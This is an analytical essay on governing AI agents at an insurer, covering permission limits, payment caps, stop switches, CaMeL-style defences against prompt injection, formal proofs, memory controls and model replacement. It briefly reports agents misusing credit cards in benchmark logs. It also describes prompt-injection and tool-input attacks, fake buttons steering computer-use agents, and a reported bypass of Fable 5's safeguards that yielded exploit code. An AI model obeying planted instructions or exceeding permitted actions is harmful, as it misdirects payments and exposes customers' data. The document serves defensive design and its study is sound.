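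McCann simulated an agent handling 200 refund requests. It made 847 proposals, of which the rules allowed 423, denied 312 and escalated 112. Each decision typically took about half a millisecond, nearly all of it spent writing to the log. The log also keeps denied proposals, so McCann could replay them under a different rule. Raising the refund limit from $500 to $1,000 would have allowed 89 of the 312. Before adopting a $300 limit, the insurer could test it on last month's letters in the same way.

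The proportions depend on how McCann designed the simulation, but at its rate of 112 escalations per 200 requests, the insurer's 10,000 letters would need 5,600 approvals a day. At two minutes each, that is about 187 hours of work.

### Giving each task the least permission it needs

Under the principle of least privilege, each task gets only the permissions it needs. The step that extracts facts needs only to read one letter, and the step that sends the acknowledgement needs only to send one message to the address on file, so neither gets permission to search the customer database.

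Permission to use a tool is often too broad. *ToolFence* (2026) describes attacks that use a permitted tool but change one of its inputs, such as the account number in a payment. It proposes restricting the inputs as well and granting permission separately for each task, so an old approval can't authorise a later action. For each small claim, the insurer could permit one payment of up to $200 to the account already on file.

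Limiting what an agent's output can change may make the agent only slightly less useful. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports results for Progent, a system that checks every tool call against written rules. It was tested on AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as managing a bank account or an inbox, with attackers' instructions hidden in material the agent reads (prompt injection). Progent cut the attacks' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The share of tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3% without an attack, but rose from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack. The tests used GPT-4o, so a current model might show a smaller improvement in security.

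### Caps, delays and a stop switch

A limit per letter doesn't stop a customer from splitting an $1,800 claim into nine letters claiming $200 each, so the insurer also needs limits per policy and per bank account over a month or longer.

A cap on total payments protects against faults that affect every letter, but it has to be high enough to cover honest claims. If 1,000 honest small claims a day average $120, they total $120,000, so the daily cap might be $150,000. Losing that much would be far better than losing $2 million, but it is still a large loss. An hourly cap works faster. Honest claims average $5,000 an hour, so pausing payments when they reach $10,000 in an hour would stop a sudden fault within the hour.

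A slow fault could stay below both caps. For those, the insurer can stage payments, which means holding each approved payment in a queue where staff can still cancel it. If a fault causes *r* wrong payments an hour, staff notice it after *T* hours and the queue holds payments for *D* hours, the number that get out is

*r* × max(0, *T* − *D*).

Five wrong payments an hour would trigger neither cap. If staff took 30 hours to notice, 150 payments worth up to $30,000 would have gone out. If each payment first waited 24 hours in a queue, 30 payments worth up to $6,000 would have gone out.

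A delay helps only if someone learns something during it. The insurer could text each customer the amount and the reason for the payment. Customers about to be underpaid would probably reply, but those about to be overpaid might not.

Some effects are also much harder to undo than others. Staff can correct a stored record, but recovering a payment usually requires the recipient's cooperation. *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) adds that no local software can guarantee that an irreversible outside action and the software's record of it will either both succeed or both fail. If the connection to the bank breaks during a payment, the insurer may not know whether the payment went through. The insurer can retry safely if it gives each payment a unique number and the bank ignores duplicates.

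The code that makes payments should contain a stop switch and check it immediately before each payment. A remote service for withdrawing permission, as He and Yu point out, can guarantee only that its answer is fairly recent. If the insurer's payment code refreshed its copy of the switch once a minute, about seven more letters could trigger payments after someone pressed it, totalling up to $1,400. Separate switches for payments and messages would let the models keep reading letters while payments stopped. Someone with the authority to use the switches also has to be on duty, so at night the hourly cap may be the only working way to stop payments.

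### Tracking untrusted data

Models can follow instructions planted in what they read, as Mane's agent usually did. Filters that look for suspicious text will miss some of these instructions. Information-flow control instead labels data by its source and carries the labels through every later step.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual rules for labelling data. One label records whether data is trusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data becomes untrusted. Another label lists who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, software compares the labels with the policy for that tool.

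If a model drafted a reply using two customers' files, only the insurer's staff could read it, and the software would refuse to send it to either customer. A rule can also combine both kinds of label. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), for example, an agent can't send an email once untrusted input and sensitive data have both entered its context.

These restrictions accumulate until the agent can hardly do anything. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two ways to relax them. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification releases restricted data. Both require someone to judge that the exception is safe. Dividing the work among more agents also slows the spread of labels, but *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that the number of connections to monitor can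 grow with the square of the number of agents.

### How CaMeL works

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a leading system of this kind, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL combines labels with the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to use one model to plan and another to read untrusted text.

Suppose a claims handler types "find the repair quote in this customer's letter and send it to our surveyor". CaMeL would proceed as follows:

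1. A privileged model sees the handler's request and the list of tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the letter, it calls a quarantined model. This model reads the letter and returns the quote, but it has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels the quote with its source and its permitted readers, and carries those labels to anything derived from it.
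5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the labels on the inputs and allows or denies the call.

If the letter contains a hidden instruction to forward the customer's file to a stranger, the file isn't forwarded, because the program has no such step. The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong quote. The policy limits the damage by blocking certain uses of untrusted data, such as setting the recipient's address.

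CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to Singh and Srinivasa. Later tests found a larger drop in task completion. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. It completed 67% of them using one model and 71% using another with its policy checks off, but only 37.5% using either model with the checks on.

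The checks blocked the attack in all 588 attack runs that finished. But without them only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded, so most of the protection came from planning before reading the data. In two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the plan would never include the tools the attacker needed.

The 37.5% comes from so few tasks that its margin of error is about 27 percentage points. But Garby and colleagues also cite a test on AgentDojo's messaging tasks in which CaMeL with policies completed only 7 of 21. The checks seem to reduce task completion most when untrusted data has to determine a payment or a message, as it often does in claims work.

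Committing to a plan in advance can make agents fail more often. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested teams of agents on 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment. Using CaMeL without policies lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Many plans failed because the agent could tell that another step was needed only after reading some data. For example, if the customer wrote "the quote is in my email of Tuesday" in a letter, a plan to read only the letter would fail.

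This favours using a frontier model as the planner, while a small specialised model could read the letters. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model in both roles, so their results don't show how well that combination would work.

### CaMeL's successors

When several CaMeL agents work together, one can copy untrusted text from a document into its instructions to another, which treats them as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues designed multi-CaMeL to prevent this. It sends instructions and data through separate channels and rejects any instruction built from a tool's output. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none of 4,745 against multi-CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by another 3.2 points.

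Much of the improvement came from older models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks it faced without any of these defences. But Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is immune.

CaMeL's approach is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because the planner has to foresee what might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write about 213 lines per task, compared with 52 on AgentDojo, and kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance. An attacker still couldn't add a step, but could use a fake button to steer the agent into a branch already in the plan. A claimant can do much the same to the insurer by describing gradual rot as a burst pipe.

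Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, which first tries its plan on a simulated bank account. The planner can endorse particular untrusted values before it sees any real data. Using three models, Randori completed between 65% and 75% of the banking tasks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents.

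Tracking could not detect the difference because the payment details came from the source the user had specified. Every claim letter puts the insurer in this position, because an untrusted source is requesting money that the insurer may well want to pay. Labels can prevent a claimant from changing the payee or obtaining other customers' files, but they can't be used to establish whether the floor was ruined.

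The insurer's fixed workflow already does the privileged model's job for ordinary letters, because a programmer wrote the steps before any letter arrived. CaMeL would help more with handlers' unpredictable requests.

### What the formal proofs establish

Garby and colleagues used Lean to prove a property called noninterference for every program in their language. If two runs differ only in data an observer isn't entitled to see, the observer will get each possible result with the same probability in both, apart from differences in whether the program finishes. The same theorem can show that untrusted data doesn't influence a trusted result. Endorsing data weakens this second protection but not confidentiality.

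CaMeL has no such theorem, and Garby and colleagues found cases where its tracking loses a label or its retries can reveal information. Their theorem assumes that developers have labelled the sources correctly and placed checks on the right tools. It also treats the tools as part of the program, so it doesn't cover a real bank's software.

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) uses Rocq, another proof checker, to show that a governed program never acts on the outside world before a governance check. Its definition of safety uses a flag that is off until the first check turns it on, and any outside action while the flag is off counts as unsafe.

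This definition alone would count a program as safe even if it was refused permission and acted anyway, because the flag comes on whatever the result of the check and then stays on. McCann's governed interpreter prevents this by checking every action and never proceeding after a refusal. *Intent-Driven Computing* includes the stronger theorem that every effect had an "allow" decision and an entry in the log.

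These proofs cover the design's rules, but the software that implements them can still have bugs. McCann compared the rules and the software on random inputs and found a real fault on the 188th. In the final comparison, on more than 70,000 inputs, he found no disagreements.

McCann's safety theorem would also hold for a system that refused every request, so it doesn't guarantee that any request is completed. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL so that a rule can require something to happen eventually. It turns a plan into a finite set of states and checks every path through the plan before any tool runs. The insurer could require that every claim a plan opens ends in a payment, a refusal by a person or an escalation. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL's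 policies can't easily express.

| Work | What the computer checked | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues | A proof about all programs in their language | Restricted data has no influence except through endorsement or a failure to finish | Whether the labels and endorsements are right |
| McCann | 454 theorems about the governed design | Every effect had permission and left a record | Whether the rules are right, and faults in the operating system or hardware |
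| Nikolaou and colleagues | Each plan before it runs | No path through the plan breaks the chosen rules | Facts known only at run time, such as who can read a shared file |
| He and Yu | 2.8 million states of a model of agent memory | No violation occurs in those states | Larger systems, and whether a memory is true |

None of this shows that a permitted action is wise. McCann says that a governed program can carry out a harmful plan if the rules authorise each step, and that whether the policy is correct is a separate question. For example, if the insurer pays $180 to someone who falsely claimed to have a burst pipe, the payment still satisfies every theorem in the table.

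### Memory and training data

Some outputs cause harm long after they are accepted. Suppose the small model misreads a letter and stores a note that the customer has made two earlier claims for the same floor. Storing the note moves no money, so the $200 limit doesn't apply. A year later, another model reads the note and flags an honest claim as suspicious.

At 38 wrong records a day, the insurer would accumulate 13,870 in a year. If records expired after 90 days unless a person had confirmed them, there would never be more than about 3,420 wrong ones at once. Expiry suits notes and summaries better than the claim file, which the insurer has to keep. Expiry also removes correct notes, so the insurer might have to ask some customers the same question twice.

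Provenance labels make errors easier to clean up. Each note should record which letter it came from, which model and version wrote it and when, and whether a person has confirmed it. If tests later show that one version misread dates, the insurer can find every note it wrote and every later record that relied on those notes.

He and Yu's design, the Continuity Kernel, controls the writing itself. A model proposes a change and names the exact version of the memory it started from. Separate software then makes one of four decisions:

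- commit, which makes the change part of the official memory
- reject
- quarantine, which stores the proposal where models won't treat it as accepted fact
- defer, which means that necessary evidence is unavailable

If another process has changed the memory in the meantime, the software rejects the proposal. It applies the permissions in force before the proposed change, so a proposal can't grant the permissions it needs. These controls keep the memory orderly, but He and Yu accept that a policy "may approve a false memory".

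The kernel doesn't control what a model learns in training, where a wrong record permanently loses its label. If the insurer retrained the small model on a month of accepted records, about 1,140 of the 261,060 would be wrong. The insurer's checks miss these errors, so retraining could make the model repeat them more often. Training only on records that handlers have confirmed would avoid much of this, but at 100 a day, collecting 10,000 would take more than three months. The insurer should also keep a list of the records used to train each version, so that it can leave out a bad batch when it retrains.

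### Approvals and their price

The $7,600 limit doesn't cover claims above $200, because a person approves those. If handlers get used to the model being right and stop reading, the model in effect approves the larger payments too. Ten wrong payments a day, at $1,800 each, would cost $18,000, more than twice the limit on automatic payments. The insurer can check how carefully handlers read by adding a few records with known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch.

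Reviewers could read more carefully if they had fewer letters to approve. Suppose 600 letters a day claim between $200 and $500. Reviewing them at two minutes each and $30 an hour costs $600 a day. Raising the automatic limit from $200 to $500 would save that money, but 38 wrong records could then cost up to $19,000 instead of $7,600. The change would save money overall only if the average loss per wrong record rose by less than about $16.

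Kolluri and colleagues suggest reducing approvals by asking people to endorse data instead of approving each action. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, a person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Their agent, Prudentia, is also given the labels and rules in advance and plans around them. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier system with the same kind of tracking. The risk is that one endorsement covers everything in the email, including any line the reader skipped. The researchers kept separate approvals for releasing confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

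They also argue that the usual tests exaggerate how much these defences reduce an agent's usefulness. The tests count a task as failed if the defended agent needs any approval, but let the undefended agent act freely. In practice, people often require approval for the undefended agent's important actions too. When they counted approvals for both agents, even basic tracking cut the number of approvals by up to a third without lowering the number of tasks completed.

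This is a good argument when someone is available to approve the action. Otherwise, a customer whose pipe bursts on a Friday night might not get $250 for an emergency plumber until Monday. The insurer could reduce such delays by automatically advancing $200 towards the final settlement, since it could deduct any amount paid by mistake from the rest of the settlement.

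## Replacing one model with another

The insurer keeps its payment caps, permissions and approval rules in its own code, so they stay in place when it changes models. This is the basis for calling the frontier model a replaceable component. How easily the model can be replaced depends on what the substitute has to match.

### Three levels of interchangeability

The lowest level is a shared programming interface. The substitute accepts requests and returns answers in the same format, so the insurer can change the model's name in a settings file and its software will still run.

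Equal measured performance is harder to achieve. It means that the two models score the same on the insurer's own tests.

The hardest level to reach is matching the old model's behaviour in rare cases, such as a letter that mentions a smell of gas in its last line. Few tests include such cases, where mistakes can have serious consequences.

Two models with equal scores can make very different errors. The insurer's frontier model handles 1,298 letters a day. Suppose it and its substitute each get 96% right and share half of their errors. After the switch, the substitute will misread about 26 letters a day that the old model would have read correctly, and correctly read about 26 that the old model would have misread. An acceptance check written around the old model's typical mistakes may miss the new ones.

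*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) tested models on 507 business workflows, including some in car insurance, and checked whether each attempt made the right changes to the company's records. Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of the workflows on a single try, and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 completed 57.4%. When a workflow counted only if the model got it right 20 times in a row, the scores fell to 47.5% and 17.6%, which widened the gap between the models from about 9 percentage points to about 30.

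Opus 5 must have been dependable on about half of the workflows and poor on many of the rest, while Kimi-K3 was erratic on far more. If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every workflow, it would have passed almost none of them 20 times in a row. A company that compared only single attempts would have badly underestimated what it would lose by switching to Kimi-K3. Many of the failed attempts also ended normally, with no error message.

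No affordable test can establish that two models behave alike in rare cases. If the substitute does something harmful once in 10,000 letters, the insurer would need to test it on about 30,000 letters for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. Reading the logs helps a little, because it can reveal behaviour that a score leaves out. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) describes agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks, which the researchers found when they had a language model help inspect the logs. For harmful behaviour that both the tests and the logs miss, the insurer has to rely on its limits on what any output can change.

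### Why a shared interface is not enough

Even the lowest level can fail in practice. *Model Triage*, dirmacs' developer notes on an agent called Pawan, records that Mistral Small 4 returned an error whenever a user's message directly followed a tool's result. Pawan inserts extra context at that point, but Mistral's model enforces a stricter message order. Gemma 4 accepted the requests but could generate reasoning for more than 15 minutes without calling a tool. A program that times out after 60 seconds would treat that as an outage.

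Instructions don't transfer well between models either. Oh My OpenCode, an open-source project that assigns different models to different agents, gives its planning agent about 1,100 lines of instructions when it runs on Claude. The project's documentation recommends detailed checklists and step-by-step procedures for that family of models. Agents that support both Claude and GPT detect which model they are running on and switch instructions, so the project maintains two sets of instructions for the same job.

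Narayanan found in tests of nine models on nine benchmarks that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. An insurer that carries over its old model's reasoning-effort setting may therefore be testing the new model at a setting that lowers its accuracy.

The same instructions can leave different models open to different failures. Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, treats this as something a developer can fix, and adapted the instructions to each model on a banking benchmark. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured success on tasks not used in the adaptation, and the full cost of the model calls, at three budget settings. The headline result matched a frontier model at 7% of its inference cost.

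At 7% of its current level, the insurer's bill would fall from $150 a day to $10.50, saving about $51,000 a year. But Nambiar's costs exclude developer time. If the insurer changed models four times a year, and an engineer earning $150,000 a year spent a month adapting instructions each time, the work would cost $50,000 a year, nearly all of the saving.

The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark includes one, but the insurer has to pay handlers to confirm facts. Matching performance on held-out tasks from the same benchmark also doesn't establish that performance would match on rare cases. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model's first score with another model's instructions is a poor indicator of how well it could do.

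### How to make the change

A careful replacement goes through five stages:

1. The insurer writes a contract for the component, which is a specification that any model in that position must meet. It fixes the fields of the record, the date format and what the model returns when a fact is missing. It also sets the highest acceptable error rate for each group of letters, the time limit, the price and how long the supplier may keep data.
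2. It builds a regression suite, a set of past letters with confirmed answers that every candidate must process. The suite includes each letter that has ever caused a serious mistake.
3. It runs both models in parallel on live letters. The system uses only the old model's records and stores the new one's for comparison.
4. It transfers the work gradually, perhaps 5% of claims for a week, then 25%, then everything. All the letters about one claim go to the same model.
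5. It keeps a way back, with the old model's instructions, settings and thresholds ready for use.

The contract's date format prevents the confusion between 4 March and 3 April. Writing the contract also forces the insurer to notice where its code depends on the old model's behaviour, such as always leaving the amount blank when a letter contains two amounts.

The insurer has to build the regression suite from its own work. UiPath's *Choosing the best model for your agent*, a guide from a company that sells automation software, recommends comparing models on the customer's own prompts, tools, data and failure scenarios. It says these tests often show that a cheaper model is good enough, or that a different one is more reliable on particular edge cases.

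Parallel running takes less human work than it seems to. Let *b* be the number of letters that only the old model gets right, *c* the number that only the new one gets right, and *n* the total. The estimated loss of accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and at 95% confidence the true loss is at most about

(*b* − *c*)/*n* + 1.645 × √(*b* + *c*)/*n*.

Suppose the insurer will accept a drop in accuracy of up to half a percentage point. Suppose also that only the first model is right on 2% of the letters, and only the second is right on another 2%. If *b* and *c* are equal, about 4,330 letters are just enough to pass. The frontier model handles that many in a little over three days, and running them through a second model at the same price costs $65.

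Handlers need to read only the letters on which the two records differ, because the others add nothing to *b* or *c*. With these error rates, the records differ on between 4% and 6% of the letters, so the reading takes at most nine hours instead of 144. This shortcut measures only the difference between the models, so it can't reveal the errors they share.

Moving work to the new model gradually limits the damage from faults that testing missed, including faults in the switch itself. OpenAI describes an incident in which a routine update removed a configuration file needed to route requests. The update had begun with server clusters that carried a large share of the traffic, so many requests failed at once, and automatic retries added to the load. With 5% of its letters moved to the new model, the insurer would expose about 65 letters a day to such a mistake.

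Returning to the old model is the stage most likely to fail, because it may depend on the supplier still offering that model. *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (This week in Claude, 2026) reports that calls to Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 began to return errors on 15 June 2026. A company that had moved from Opus 4 to Fable 5 at its launch on 9 June, keeping Opus 4 in reserve, would have lost Fable 5 on 12 June and Opus 4 on 15 June.

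### When a model disappears

Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI lost access to models in four different ways between March and July 2026.

| Event | How long it lasted | Could another model from the same developer take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, 3 March | Still in force after a court ruling on 25 September | No |
| US export controls on Claude Fable 5, 12 June | 19 days | Yes |
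| Anthropic retires Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, 15 June | Permanent | Yes |
| Network failure disrupts OpenAI's services, 23 July | Under 7 hours | Not reliably |

OpenAI (2026) traces the July disruption, the most ordinary of these, to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic to and from one region. After a partial recovery, the provider's automatic protection against attacks caused a second wave of failures. Some customers saw errors from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time, both on ChatGPT and on the interface that other companies' software uses. If the insurer's frontier model failed completely for that long, about 360 letters would be waiting.

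A government directive led to Fable 5's withdrawal. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the directive gave no details of the national security concern. The ban on foreign nationals applied even to those employed by Anthropic, and the resulting suspension also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic's other models kept working.

Anthropic later explained that the order followed the Amazon researchers' report on getting around Fable 5's safeguards. In one case, the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit. By Anthropic's account, models still on sale could do what had prompted the order, so customers could not have predicted the withdrawal by comparing models' abilities.

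The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day. Customers who rented it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Fable 5 came back with the stricter hacking classifier, which researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested. Anthropic also publicly committed to giving the government early access to test new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant ways around those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. In its post, Anthropic described these commitments as an extension of existing work and did not call them conditions of the release.

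Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, so it was in effect a new version under the old name. A careful customer would have rerun its regression suite before switching back.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, was over terms of use. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

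When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that military contractors must end all commercial activity with Anthropic, "effective immediately". President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology at once, as Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) recounts. Formal letters dated 3 March then made Anthropic the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

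Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department of War had relied on two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. In September, a divided D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other, which was made under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Press Rundown, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued integration into its systems a national security risk. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review.

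The appeals court upheld restrictions that are narrower than those Hegseth announced. They cover the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, so a contractor may keep using Claude for its other customers. To comply, the contractor has to find every program that calls Claude, including products bought from other suppliers, and work out which calls are for Pentagon work. In a governed system, the policy layer can remove Claude from the permitted models for those requests, and the contractor can use the log to show that this happened. Without that layer, a company whose engineers call Claude directly from 50 programs has to check each one.

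A substitute also had to come from a supplier willing to accept the department's terms, which no benchmark measures. The ruling could also affect other suppliers that restrict how customers use their models. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology industry association CCIA warns of greater uncertainty for contractors. Contractors would depend less on a developer's decisions if they ran open-weight models on their own hardware, though the House chairs' proposal would rule out Chinese ones for federal work.

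### The market for interchangeability

Several companies now sell services for switching between models. OpenRouter, the largest, puts more than 400 models from over 80 providers behind a single interface and processes more than 10 trillion tokens a day. On 19 August 2026, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it. Neither company disclosed the price, but Dina's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (2026) cites reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion. Investors had valued OpenRouter at about $1.3 billion earlier in the year. Stripe completed the purchase on 10 November, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026).

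*Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026) concludes that routing turns models into "interchangeable commodities". Their interfaces are interchangeable, and for easy work perhaps their performance is too. The insurer can switch to a different model through OpenRouter within minutes, but it still has to test that model itself, because OpenRouter has no confirmed answers for the insurer's letters. Mills also reports that even people in the routing business don't generally expect routing to put the frontier developers out of business.

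Some observers worry more about Stripe's position as the buyer of OpenRouter than about the technology. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* (2026) points out that Stripe already provides payment services to companies that sell models, so it is now on both sides of the sale. In January, Stripe had also bought Metronome, whose software measures and bills usage. Forrester expects that these businesses together could show Stripe which models each customer uses, for what work and at what price.

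OpenRouter has promised that nothing will change. It says it will keep every model "on equal footing" and route requests only in the user's interests. Stripe quotes OpenRouter's chief executive on the need for a "neutral layer". Customers can't easily verify this promise, because a router that slightly favoured one provider would look much like one with slightly different quality estimates. The insurer can protect itself by naming the model in each request, so that OpenRouter only passes the request on.

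Competition should provide some protection too. The finance software company Ramp launched a rival router on the day Stripe announced the deal, and Meta is reportedly developing one. Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, suggests that routing could become a commodity and that Stripe could accept this, since it can focus on customer relationships over the margin on each call. Changing routers is also easier than changing models, as long as the insurer keeps the logs and rules itself.

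Every request through a router also depends on the router staying up. If two models are each available a share *a* of the time, their failures are independent, and the router is available a share *a*ᵣ, then the whole arrangement is available

*a*ᵣ × [1 − (1 − *a*)²].

With *a* at 99.5%, one model alone is down for about 44 hours a year. Two models behind a router that is up 99.9% of the time are down for about 9 hours, nearly all of it from the router's own failures. The router is still worth having, but adding a third or fourth model would barely reduce downtime.

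### The case for committing to one model

Opponents of interchangeability argue that a system built closely around one model performs better. Nambiar's adapted prompts and the 1,100-line instructions for Claude both support this. A system that uses only the features all models share also gives up whatever its best model does better than the others.

The insurer could gain a lot by committing to one frontier model. Suppose that tuning everything to that model makes it right on one more letter in every hundred. That would prevent 13 wrong records a day and, at $50 each, save about $237,000 a year. If the model then became unavailable for 19 days, as Fable 5 did, having handlers process its letters at $1 each would cost about $25,000. On these figures, the insurer should tune to one model and accept the interruption.

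The weak point is finding the handlers, because the letters would take 43 hours of work a day and the insurer would suddenly need five or six extra people. If the exclusion were permanent, the insurer would also have to rebuild the system for another model, with no substitute ready.

Tuning a system closely to one model doesn't have to make that model hard to replace. AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026) describes a large switch between models at Revolut, a financial technology company, based on a talk by David Abitbol, who leads its infrastructure. Revolut had limited its engineers' use of Claude Code because some spent heavily without a clear return. It then made open GLM models on its own hardware the default for coding and kept frontier services for exceptions. It tuned the software that serves the GLM models closely to its 56 graphics processors.

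Abitbol reports that coding time improved by about 60% and the time to finish a feature by about 70% when GLM 5.1 arrived. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of changing models from other causes, and Abitbol attributes the gains to engineers using AI for more tasks once it was no longer rationed. The results are therefore weak evidence that GLM is as good as Claude, but they show that a company can leave one model and then integrate deeply with another.

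A company finds it hard to leave a supplier mostly because of what it stores there, such as a fine-tuned version of a rented model or an agent's memory. The insurer can take its letters, confirmed answers and instructions anywhere, so it can tune a main model and a spare separately against the same contract, though tuning each one takes an engineer's time.

A second objection is that a spare model nobody uses will fail when someone needs it, because its instructions go out of date, its access key expires, or its supplier changes the version. A spare with a 50% chance of failing when called would still leave 22 of those 44 hours of downtime. One that always starts correctly would leave about 13 minutes, if the two models' failures were independent.

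OpenRouter (2026) describes two outages in February, of 38 and 35 minutes, that show how this happens. OpenRouter normally checks customers' access keys against a cache, a fast temporary store run by another company, and only a small fraction of checks go to its main database. When the cache failed and lost its contents, every check went to the database and overloaded it. At the worst point of the first outage, 80% to 90% of requests failed. Many customers got a message saying their account didn't exist, and some wasted time looking for a fault in their own settings.

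The database was in use every day, though only lightly. An insurer that sends 5% of its frontier letters to the spare would keep the instructions current and collect about 1,950 results a month, but it wouldn't learn whether the spare can take the full load. To find out, it has to switch everything over occasionally, perhaps for one day a month. Even after a successful drill, it won't know what happens when a popular model fails and thousands of other companies turn to the same substitute within minutes.

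The insurer can handle short outages more simply by having its software hold most claim letters in a queue, since they can wait seven hours. The software can send only urgent letters, such as those about exposed wiring, to a handler.
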